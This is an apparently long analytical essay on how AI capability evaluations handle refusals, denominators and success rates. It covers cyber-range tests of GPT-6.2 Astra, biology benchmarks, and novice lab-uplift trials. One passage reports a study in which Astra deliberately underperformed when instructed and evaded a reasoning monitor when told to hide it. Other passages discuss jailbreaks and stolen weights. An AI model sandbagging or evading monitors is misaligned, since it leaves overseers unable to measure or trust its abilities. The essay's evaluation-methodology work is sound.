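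Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the agency's warning that the results don't prove AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". The NCSC still considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that don't meet its recommended security standards. It thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks.

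That inference is sensible because many companies are less well secured than Zero Energy, but it isn't certain, since their networks are often larger and some have staff monitoring them. The NCSC's advice to take unnecessary systems off the internet and patch the rest within hours doesn't depend on an exact success rate. The agency had already seen criminals using weaker AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported a week earlier that attackers were combining automated hacking software with open models or illegally resold access to AI services, and that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new.

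In response, OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the public version launched with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for users who want broader access. This is a good reason not to apply the 100% success rate to the public version. But without results from Zero Energy with those safeguards on, outsiders can't tell how much lower the rate would be.

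### Conclusions that survive the conditions

The best-supported conclusion is that both Astra models can turn a foothold into a break-in on at least one hardened network, without human help or a planted route. The missing run, the small sample and the lack of security staff don't undermine that conclusion. Based on this test, computing costs are also unlikely to hold back attackers who have such a model and a similar target.

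AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical. That rating partly concerns new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, and a sceptic could object that an end-to-end attack includes getting the foothold. But OpenAI has other evidence, including GPT-6 Astra's attacks on a released browser and an operating system, so the setup error alone is a poor reason to reject the rating.

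The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is good evidence of progress if Sol faced the same set-up. In that case, the extra access was not enough by itself to take over the network, because Sol had it and still failed. News coverage doesn't give the number of Sol's attempts, but even a small number would make luck an unlikely explanation. If Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra were equally able and Sol had only two attempts, the probability that both failures among the 14 runs would be Sol's is 1 in 91.

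Sol's own success rate would be much less certain after only two or three failures. After three, the upper end of the exact 95% interval would be 71%, compared with 26% after 12. AISI also thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so zero successes don't show that the model is incapable.

Shared conditions can also help one model more than another. Perhaps only Astra was skilled enough to use the extra access. If so, fixing the router might have left every model with zero successes, and results on the range would no longer have reflected Astra's greater hacking skill.

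The jump from no successes to 100% probably exaggerates the difference in general ability. Raising the success rate of each step from 85% to 99% raises the success rate of a 20-step attack from 4% to 82%. Other tests show a smaller but still large improvement. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-step attacks, rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On the hard challenges in FrontierCyber, the success rate rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any challenges in the hardest category, "Elite".

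AISI plans to test other companies' models on Zero Energy. Astra's successes prove that a capable model can solve the network, which gives those tests the positive control that OpenAI's 2025 range lacked. If a dangerous model would succeed in 74% of attempts, four failures would divide the odds that the tested model is dangerous by about 200 under Kaur's formula. Once AISI fixes the router, it will need to run Astra again, because success on the easier version doesn't prove that the corrected version can be solved.

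## Biology tests when the model refuses to answer

AISI tested the two Astra models with their cyber safeguards off, so refusals were unlikely to lower the success rate much. Biology tests often use a version of the model that still refuses, and GPT-6 Astra declined more than a quarter of the questions on one such test. Testers can count a refusal as a wrong answer, leave it out of the denominator, or avoid most refusals by testing a helpful-only version. OpenAI also publishes a score that counts every refusal as a right answer.

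### Four tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI uses four question sets to judge whether a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, which is its "High" threshold for biology. One of them, TroubleshootingBench, has 156 questions. Scientists with PhDs wrote 52 laboratory protocols they had used, then described three failed experiments for each. The model has to work out what went wrong and how to fix it.

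OpenAI reports that Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% when "refusal-adjusted". OpenAI's threshold is 36.4%, the 80th percentile among 12 experts. With so few experts, that percentile depends on the scores of the best two or three.

OpenAI's "refusal-adjusted" scores count refusals as successes, to get a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. The term is easy to misread because the same system card also includes "refusal-corrected" scores, which leave refusals out. Those scores come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks.

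Let c be the share of all questions that the model answered correctly, r the share it refused, and u the success rate it would have had on the refused questions. If it had answered everything, its score would have been

c + r × u

OpenAI's lower score assumes that Astra would have got every refused question wrong (u = 0), and its higher score assumes that Astra would have got them all right (u = 1). If refusals earned no marks in the lower score, the gap between the two scores is the refusal rate r, about 15%. Leaving refusals out gives c / (1 − r), or 57%, which assumes that Astra would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others. If Astra had answered every question, it would have scored between 48% and 63%. A reader who mistook 63.46% for a score with refusals left out would wrongly conclude that Astra had refused 24% of the questions and could have scored as high as 72%.

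The middle column below is calculated in the same way for all four tests.

| Test | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals count as right | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, published protocols | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
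| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra passes the virology test and TroubleshootingBench however OpenAI scores refusals, and it fails ProtocolQA either way.

Counting refusals as right is reasonable for avoiding a missed danger, but it is a poor way to compare models. Suppose two models would each get half the questions right if they answered them all, but one refuses 5% at random and the other refuses 20% at random. They score 52.5% and 60% if refusals count as right, but 47.5% and 40% if refusals count as wrong, which reverses their order. Only leaving refusals out gives both models 50%.

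Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests. OpenAI therefore attributes most of the very large jumps in its scores to safety training rather than new ability. The LessWrong essay *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* also says the jumps are likely artifacts of the adjustment, and treats the biology results as a reason to lower its estimate of Astra's capabilities.

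### The test where refusals decide the result

The tacit-knowledge test has 60 multiple-choice questions about things people usually learn only by working in a laboratory. Astra's scores correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and six wrong answers. The threshold is 48 right answers, so Astra would have passed if it had correctly answered at least ten of the 16 questions it refused.

That seems likely, since Astra correctly answered 38 of the 44 questions it didn't refuse. Each question has four options, so even guessing on the refused questions would have added about four correct answers and raised the score to 70%. The 63.3% score therefore underestimates Astra's ability, unless the model would have done worse than chance on those questions.

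A comparison with o3 supports the same conclusion. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 had scored above 63% on this test. Taken at face value, Astra's 63.3% would mean almost no progress in 17 months.

OpenAI's choice of threshold matters as much here as its treatment of refusals. For the other three tests it uses the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but for this one it uses 80%, the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question. The o3 system card reports that the 80th-percentile expert scored 63%. With 63% as the threshold, Astra would have passed narrowly even with every refusal counted as wrong, but so would o3, which OpenAI did not rate as High.

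GPT-6 Sol, a later model than the GPT-5.6 Sol that METR tested, came even closer to the threshold. OpenAI reports a score of 79.2%, equivalent to 47.5 of 60 questions, but doesn't state how it treated refusals. If it counted them as wrong, replacing a single refusal with a correct answer would have put the model over the threshold.

None of this changed OpenAI's decisions. It treated Astra as High after the model passed three of the four tests, counting the tacit-knowledge test. It also treated GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna as High, although each passed only two. The tacit-knowledge result would matter more to a company that added safeguards only after a model passed most of its tests.

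### Which questions models refuse

LatchBio, a biology software company, found in *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* that models don't refuse at random, so leaving refusals out can distort results. It tested 16 combinations of model and scaffold on 61 routine research tasks and 46 invented tasks that hide a biological hazard in the attached data. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often.

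LatchBio thinks that models and filters react mainly to wording. The routine tasks contained terms such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion", while the hazardous tasks were deliberately written without obvious warning words. The gap between the two refusal rates was also wider for tasks involving organisms that need stricter laboratory precautions.

The refused questions are therefore likely to be those that name dangerous organisms, and these may be harder or easier than the rest. Astra's TroubleshootingBench score of 57%, which leaves out refusals, could be too high or too low. If Astra would have answered 30% of the refused questions correctly, its full score would be about 53%. If it would have answered 80% correctly, its full score would be about 60%.

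Testers can narrow the range by separating refusals by source. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), the paper behind LatchBio's article, uses software to classify each run as a refusal by the provider's filter, a scaffold error or a genuine attempt. On the routine tasks, the filter blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's runs, while the model itself declined 4%. A developer can switch off the filter and repeat the blocked runs, which leaves far fewer unknown answers.

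Repeated attempts also help. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, gives each model ten attempts per task. Some models refused every attempt at a task, while others refused only some and completed the rest. Testers can estimate a model's ability on a task from the attempts it did not refuse, so its ability remains unknown only on tasks it always refused. This assumes that whatever led the model to refuse one attempt did not also affect how well it did on the others.

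A refusal can also contain part of the answer. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on a task about getting past the safety screening of DNA orders, and the model partly or completely refused 23% of attempts. Even when it refused, it typically submitted a partly correct solution. In a separate series of protein-design tasks, the model often declined, suggested a safer alternative, and then gave information that met the original request. On several of these tasks, the average score was higher than the share of attempts without a refusal, so some refused attempts must have scored above zero.

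SecureBio's corrected score drops those attempts, including any useful content they contain. That is defensible when the aim is to measure how well the model does when it tries. Grading what the model wrote would be better for judging misuse, because an attacker can use the information whatever comes before it.

OpenAI's upper limit holds only if its automatic detectors catch every refusal and the model tries its best on the remaining questions. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. If a model held back on the biology tests without saying so, OpenAI would count those answers as wrong, and even the "refusal-adjusted" score would be too low. These results don't show that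 Astra did this on the biology tests, where nobody told it to underperform.

### SecureBio's refusal-corrected scores

SecureBio's best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. The model has to pick out every true statement from a list and gets no partial credit. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, and o3 scored 43.8% in 2025.

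The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers viruses that experts consider especially open to misuse, and World Class Bio (WCB) has 96 questions on knowledge that only a few specialists have. The scores below all come from pre-release or released versions of models that could still refuse to answer.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VCT | 52.0% | Not reported | 57.8% |
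| HPCT | 64.7% | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| WCB | 53.2% | 67.6% | 61.6% |

OpenAI's virology test in the previous table uses the VCT's 322 questions, so Astra has published scores of 55.8%, 57.8% and 63.1% on the same set, though SecureBio and OpenAI may have tested different versions of the model. All three scores are far above the experts' average, regardless of the scoring rule.

Comparisons between models are less reliable. Astra's score on WCB is 6 points below GPT-5.6 Sol's, but OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's results does not give either model's refusal rate. If Astra declined more questions, the two percentages cover different sets of questions. SecureBio could check the comparison by using only the questions that both models answered.

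How refusals are counted can change which of two models ranks higher. With refusals excluded, GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% on WCB and GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. But GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions, while GPT-5.5 refused only 4.9%. If refusals count as wrong, GPT-5.4 falls to about 48%, behind GPT-5.5 at about 51%.

A refusal-corrected score is almost uninformative when a model refuses nearly every question. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the HPCT questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on the ones it answered. If it answered exactly a tenth of the questions and got 70% of those right, its score with every question answered could be anything from 7% to 97%. SecureBio sensibly adds a warning sign to this result on its chart, and fades the point for any model that refused more than a quarter of a test.

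The way refusals are counted can also change which model ranks first. LatchBio ran 22 combinations of model and scaffold on BioSecBench-Function, which tests whether agents can work out what a pathogen's genes and proteins do. Claude Opus 5 led with 50.3% when refusals were excluded, but xAI's Grok 4.6 led with 44.1% when they counted as failures. These results imply that Opus 5 refused at least about an eighth of its runs and Grok 4.6 at most about an eighth.

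A related test, *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (2026), reports the shares of correct, incorrect and refused runs alongside its pass rate. Readers can use those three shares to calculate every score in this section except the helpful-only one. The pass rate excludes refusals but counts timeouts as incorrect, because experts using the right methods finish well within the time limit.

### Accuracy and precision in LAB-Bench

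Biology testers faced a similar choice before safety refusals became common. LAB-Bench, a 2024 set of research questions that includes the original ProtocolQA, lets a model decline when it lacks enough information. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a literature-search tool, defines three measures. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, precision is the share of those answers that are right, and accuracy is the share of all questions it gets right. So

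accuracy = coverage × precision

On LAB-Bench's questions about biological databases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was correct on 50.6% of the questions it answered (its precision), compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o. But Claude answered only a quarter of the questions and GPT-4o almost half, so GPT-4o had the higher accuracy across all questions, at 20.0% compared with Claude's 12.8%.

The word "superhuman" in the title of *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) fits the paper's precision result but not its accuracy result. The paper tested an AI system called PaperQA2 on 248 questions that require finding a particular scientific paper. PaperQA2's precision was 85.2%, compared with 73.8% for people who had or were studying for a PhD in biology or a related science, but its accuracy was 66.0%, slightly below their 67.7%.

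When a model declines to answer because it lacks knowledge, that is evidence about its ability, since it usually would not have got the answer right. Accuracy is therefore a fair measure of what the model can do, though precision matters more to a scientist who has to trust its answers. A safety refusal is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't know the answer, so counting safety refusals as successes can make sense as an upper limit, but counting "insufficient information" responses that way would be absurd.

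Benchmark designers have since moved towards reporting accuracy as a single measure. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) does this and mostly asks for written answers. Models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on it than on the equivalent parts of LAB-Bench, which the researchers attribute to written answers and more realistic tasks. If a model refuses some of those tasks for safety reasons, accuracy alone will not distinguish its refusals from its wrong answers.

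### Helpful-only versions

Testing a "helpful-only" version of a model, which doesn't refuse, gives a measured score instead of a range of possible scores. For example, one of OpenAI's tests of o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 asked for long written answers about five stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release. The helpful-only versions scored above 20% on every stage, while the versions OpenAI planned to launch refused every question about operational planning.

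A tester with only the release versions would have recorded zero on those questions and learned nothing about the models' knowledge. OpenAI concluded that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but did not rate them as High. It also warned that its models were close to being able to help novices.

The o3 tests also included ProtocolQA, where the median expert scored 42%. Only a helpful-only o3 with web access reached that level. The combination makes it hard to tell how much of its score came from removing refusals and how much from browsing. OpenAI also noted that people might have discussed the published questions online.

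For Astra, OpenAI ran both versions on several tests for its higher, "Critical" threshold, which concerns helping experts to design new threats.

| Test | Ordinary version | Helpful-only version | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of mutations on a human protein (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
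| Evolution of bacterial viruses (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The helpful-only version did worse on the first test. OpenAI doesn't explain why. The difference could be due to chance or to the extra training that removes refusals, which can also reduce a model's ability. On tasks that the ordinary version is unlikely to refuse, its score may be the better measure of capability.

OpenAI reported whichever result was closer to the threshold. Taking the better of two scores tends to exaggerate ability a little, as Irregular's best-harness rates do. That is acceptable in a test meant to rule out danger, and it changed nothing here because neither version came near a threshold. Astra wasn't the strongest model on every test, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.35 on the third, closer to the threshold than either version of Astra.

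Running a helpful-only version can also rule out refusal as an explanation for failure. Both versions of Astra scored 0% on an older test in which one of five candidate proteins binds to a target. Someone who knew that exactly one was right and guessed at random would score 20%. Because the helpful-only version also scored zero, refusals can't explain the result, and the cause was probably something else in how Astra approached the task. OpenAI is retiring the test for other reasons.

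The text of Astra's system card gives no helpful-only scores for the four High tests, where refusals made the most difference. A helpful-only run of the 60 tacit-knowledge questions would probably have taken little work, and it would have replaced the range of 63% to 90% with a direct estimate. SecureBio used a helpful-only Astra for its agent tasks, including a version of the DNA-screening task that GPT-5.5 had often refused. Astra scored 0.728, and the helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.726. These scores are practically the same, though OpenAI calls Astra's a new high.

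### Ability, the released product and stolen models

A company deciding whether a model needs safeguards should use the rate for the model's helpful-only version, or the upper end of the range if it has no such version. Counting refusals as wrong answers would be circular, because the safeguards themselves would make the model look as if it didn't need them.

The same rate applies if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A thief could train the model not to refuse and run it without the company's filters. OpenAI encrypts Astra's saved versions, which makes theft less likely but does not change what a thief could do with stolen weights.

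For the released product, refusals are real failures from an attacker's point of view. The chance of getting a useful answer is

P(useful answer) = P(model answers) × P(right | model answers)

Suppose a model would get 60% of dangerous questions right if it never refused, but it answers only 3% of them. A user would get right answers to 1.8% of the questions. If a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat the safeguards) raised the share answered to 50%, the user would get right answers to 30%. The model's 60% accuracy might also fall, because an elaborate jailbreak can distract it, so the helpful-only rate is probably a reasonable upper estimate for a jailbroken model.

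The scores that count refusals as wrong measure the first factor poorly. The VCT leaves out openly hazardous material, so a model will probably refuse real requests for help with a weapon more often than it refuses test questions. In OpenAI's separate refusal tests, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biology prompts and 97.0% of dual-use ones, even without the production filters. By contrast, it answered almost three quarters of the tacit-knowledge questions.

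Those refusal tests don't establish the risk from a released product either, because attackers can reword a question or ask again. If a model refused 23% of attempts at random, it would refuse three times in a row only about 1% of the time. A model that refuses a question consistently gives much better protection, although SecureBio found that harmless-sounding framings sometimes weakened GPT-5.5's refusals. To estimate the risk, testers would have to let skilled people keep trying against the full system, with its filters on, and grade whatever they got.

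## Laboratory trials with novices: whole procedures or single steps

Question sets measure what a model knows, but not whether an untrained person could use that knowledge in a laboratory. The most direct way to find out is to put novices in a laboratory, give half of them access to AI, and count how many in each group succeed. The denominator is then the number of participants, some of whom may drop out, skip tasks or get stuck partway.

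### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies what AI can do in biology, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two arms. The 76 people in one arm could use only the internet, while the 77 in the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests.

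Participants had 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks. Three "core" tasks stood in for the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The other two were accurate pipetting and measuring RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which arm they came from.

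| Outcome | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Cloning | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
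| Pipetting | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |

Before the trial, the researchers chose success on all three core tasks as the main outcome. The AI arm did slightly worse on this outcome, but only nine people succeeded in total, and two more successes in the AI arm would have put it ahead.

The researchers had expected far more successes, with rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They were nearly right about cell culture without AI (53% expected, 55% observed) but much too optimistic about cloning (58.5% expected, 18% observed) and virus production (42% expected, 12% observed). At the observed success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% as reliably as they had planned would take about 350 people per arm.

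The result still rules out a very large effect. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the result. The median predictions were 12% without AI and 27% with it, a gap of 15 percentage points. The trial's 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 9.9 points in favour of the internet arm to 6.9 points in favour of AI.

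After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model that combined all five tasks. In this model, AI multiplied success on a typical task by an estimated 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), with a 78% probability that AI helps. The researchers conclude that AI gave a modest benefit. That is probably the best single guess, but it depends on whether AI's effects on easier tasks, such as pipetting, are informative about its effects on harder ones.

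### Everyone assigned, or everyone who stayed

Random assignment makes the two arms similar at the start, apart from chance differences. Comparing everyone assigned to each arm, including those who quit, preserves that similarity. Medical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis, and Hong and colleagues used it for their main results.

Another analysis included only the 128 people, 64 in each arm, who attended at least 35 sessions. In this group, the success rates on cell culture were higher, at 80% with AI and 62.5% without. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if AI made no difference, fell from 0.059 to 0.025, which is below the usual cut-off of 0.05. A writer could therefore report the effect as significant or not significant, depending on the denominator they chose.

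The choice of denominator made little difference here. Similar numbers dropped out of each arm (13 with AI and 12 without), and the gap grew from 14 to 17 points. The researchers also ran a separate significance test for each of four tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about 19% of the time.

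The rates for everyone assigned show what happens when a group of novices gets access to AI, including those who lose interest. The rates for participants who stayed are more relevant to a determined attacker, who is more like them. But if people who struggled without AI had quit sooner, those left in the internet arm would have been unusually able, and comparing only the participants who stayed would have understated AI's benefit.

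### How AI can help everyone and appear to harm

Counting only people who reached a particular step is riskier, because AI may affect who gets there. In this invented trial, each arm has 100 people, half careful and half careless. AI helps both kinds of people reach step 3, the last step, and also helps them pass it.

| | Internet only | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful people who reach step 3 | 20 | 30 |
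| Careless people who reach step 3 | 5 | 40 |
| Careful people who pass it | 12 of 20 (60%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Careless people who pass it | 1 of 5 (20%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Success among those who reached step 3 | 13 of 25 (52%) | 31 of 70 (44%) |
| Success among everyone assigned | 13 of 100 (13%) | 31 of 100 (31%) |

AI more than doubles the number of successes, but it seems to hurt performance if the analysis covers only people who reached step 3. Four in five of those people are careful in the group without AI, while most in the AI group are careless people who would otherwise have failed earlier. The people who reached step 3 are therefore not comparable across the two groups, even though participants were assigned at random.

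The real trial had a similar filter, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Among everyone assigned, success at virus production was 1.54 times as common with AI as without it. Among those who had passed cell culture, 14 of 53 (26%) succeeded with AI and 9 of 42 (21%) without it, a ratio of 1.23. Some of AI's apparent benefit in virus production therefore came from getting more people through the earlier task. The 1.23 may understate AI's help with virus production itself if AI helped weaker participants pass cell culture.

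### Four denominators for cloning

Rates among people who reached a step still help show where they failed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND of the AI arm's chat transcripts and notebooks. To succeed at cloning, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a list, choose a suitable method, and assemble the fragments by hand.

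| People counted in the AI arm | Successes | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone assigned | 12 of 77 | 16% |
| Everyone who requested materials | 12 of 60 | 20% |
| Those first recorded as requesting the right materials | 12 of 56 | 21% |
| Those whose last attempt used the right fragments and method | 12 of 29 | 41% |

The original analysis counted a request as correct even if it included wrong fragments alongside the right ones. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. If the denominator is the 56 people who had the right materials, the failure rate is 79%, and hands-on skill looks like the main obstacle. If it is the 29 who used the right combination and method, the rate falls to 59%, and more of the failures are attributed to choices people made at a computer, where the models often gave bad advice.

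This changes what the trial implies about later models. If all 60 people had made the right choices and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have finished, or 32%, compared with 18% in the internet arm. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. If the 31 who chose incorrectly had made the right choices but succeeded half as often as the others, the rate would be about 24%. The 41% alone doesn't show that AI helped, since it covers only one arm.

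### Why step rates don't multiply

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary of the trial, describes the chance of completing all three core tasks as the product of the chances for each task. Multiplying the rates for everyone assigned gives 2.0% with AI and 1.2% without. The actual rates were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without, so the product is too low for both arms and reverses their order.

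The product is correct only if success on one task says nothing about success on another. Otherwise, as with finding and exploiting a software flaw, each rate should cover only the people who managed the earlier tasks. For cell culture, virus production and cloning, in that order, the trial's counts give

with AI: 53/77 × 14/53 × 4/14 = 4/77

internet only: 42/76 × 9/42 × 5/9 = 5/76

Simple multiplication fails because people who were good at one task tended to be good at the others, as the last fraction in each line shows. Of the people who had managed the other two tasks, 29% with AI and 56% without also managed cloning, compared with 16% and 18% of everyone assigned. The gap between 29% and 56% isn't evidence that AI made cloning harder, because those percentages cover only people who had completed the other tasks.

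A five-step procedure shows how large the error can be. Suppose that half of all people pass each step. If the steps are independent, 0.5^5, or 3%, pass all five. If half the people are skilled and pass each step 90% of the time, while the rest pass 10% of the time, the rate for each step is still 50%, but the rate for the whole procedure is

0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.1^5 = 0.295

or about 30%. If the same people pass every step, it is 50%, and if nobody who passes step 1 can pass step 2, it is zero.

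AI's effect on success at the whole procedure also depends on how much the same people tend to pass every step. Raising the success rate on each of five steps from 50% to 60% multiplies overall success by about 2.5 if the steps are independent, but by only 1.2 if the same people pass every step. So it would be wrong to cube the trial's estimate of 1.42 for a typical task and conclude that AI nearly triples success on three tasks. The Bayesian model's estimate for the core tasks was 1.32.

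Counting the steps on which AI users did better can also mislead, because participants must pass the early steps to reach the later ones, so a lead at the start of a task tends to persist. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI arm had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model of progress that accounts for the order of the steps, they estimated the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

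Even the "whole workflow" was not one connected procedure. The researchers supplied the DNA needed for virus production, so participants who failed at cloning could still succeed at that task. Participants also did not have to equip a laboratory or obtain supplies. Both simplifications make the 5.2% and 6.6% too high as estimates for a real project. The eight-week limit may have the opposite effect, because an attacker could take much longer.

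### Anthropic's planning trials and the fivefold threshold

Anthropic has run controlled trials of planning, which are cheaper and faster than laboratory work. It compares AI with the internet because the internet is the easiest alternative for an attacker to use. In its 2025 trials of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a list of key steps.

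| Group | Average score | Ratio to the internet group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable, and that a ratio of at least 5, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. The internet group scored 25%, so even if every AI user had scored 100%, the ratio would have been only 4. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the two scores, that threshold could not have been met either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

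The 2.8 threshold was reachable, but the result depended heavily on a small control group. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, Opus 4's ratio would have been above 2.8 with no change in what its users wrote. Anthropic reports an error of ±13 points for the internet group's score, so a 3-point difference would be unremarkable.

A ratio doesn't reveal the base rate. A rise from 1% to 3% is threefold, and so is a rise from 30% to 90%. Among 1,000 people who try, the first adds 20 successes and the second adds 600. The expected number of additional successes is

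number of people who try × (rate with AI − rate without AI)

so a fixed ratio is a poor threshold for risk. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% reaches a fivefold threshold, while a rise from 25% to 100% does not. A difference alone is also incomplete, because two extra successes per 100 attackers is a much bigger change for a country that expected almost none than for one that already expected 30. Reporting both rates lets readers calculate either measure.

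The scores also measure partial credit, not success rates. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so no plan would have worked, with or without Claude. Opus 4's users, who scored 63%, earned more partial credit, much as participants in the laboratory trial got further through the steps without finishing more often.

Anthropic sensibly judged 2.53 too close to the threshold to rule out dangerous help from Opus 4, and released the model with stronger safeguards than Sonnet 4. Anthropic itself calls text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies for real-world scenarios", and Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked whether companies' biology tests even measure an amateur's chance of making a weapon.

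Anthropic ran two more trials for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biology scenario. No plan was fully viable.

### Reassurance that may not last

Forecasters responded cautiously to the laboratory trial. Parry and colleagues had also asked them for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. After they learned the trial's result, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. When asked to suppose that a repeat of the trial had found 5% succeeding without AI and 25% with it, the forecasters gave a median of 0.7%, only about double the original 0.3% despite the fivefold effect in the laboratory.

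One of the trial's senior researchers, writing for METR (2026), also thinks the result suggests less risk than most experts had inferred from question sets, but warns that a trial measures the model and the user's skill together. Novices may be slow to learn how to use AI well. In the AI arm, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped the models diagnose problems. An attacker with months to practise might get more out of the same model. The trial also left out experienced biologists, whom AI might help in more dangerous ways.

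*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor defence. The trial partly supports this, since 55% of the internet arm mastered cell culture and five of its 76 members completed all three core tasks. Comparing the arms can't reveal the risk from what novices can do without AI, because that risk would be the same in both.

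AI also seems to help more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, contrasts the trial with a study in which novices using AI were 4.16 times as accurate as an internet-only group on eight sets of computer-based tasks. That ratio isn't directly comparable with the trial's, because it is based on answering questions, while the trial's is based on completing three laboratory tasks.

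The laboratory result is also out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle badly worded questions better. As of November 2026, the researchers described laboratory trials with more advanced models as future work. The original trial cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR therefore proposes running trials about twice a year, separately from company releases, to check whether the faster tests still predict what people can do.

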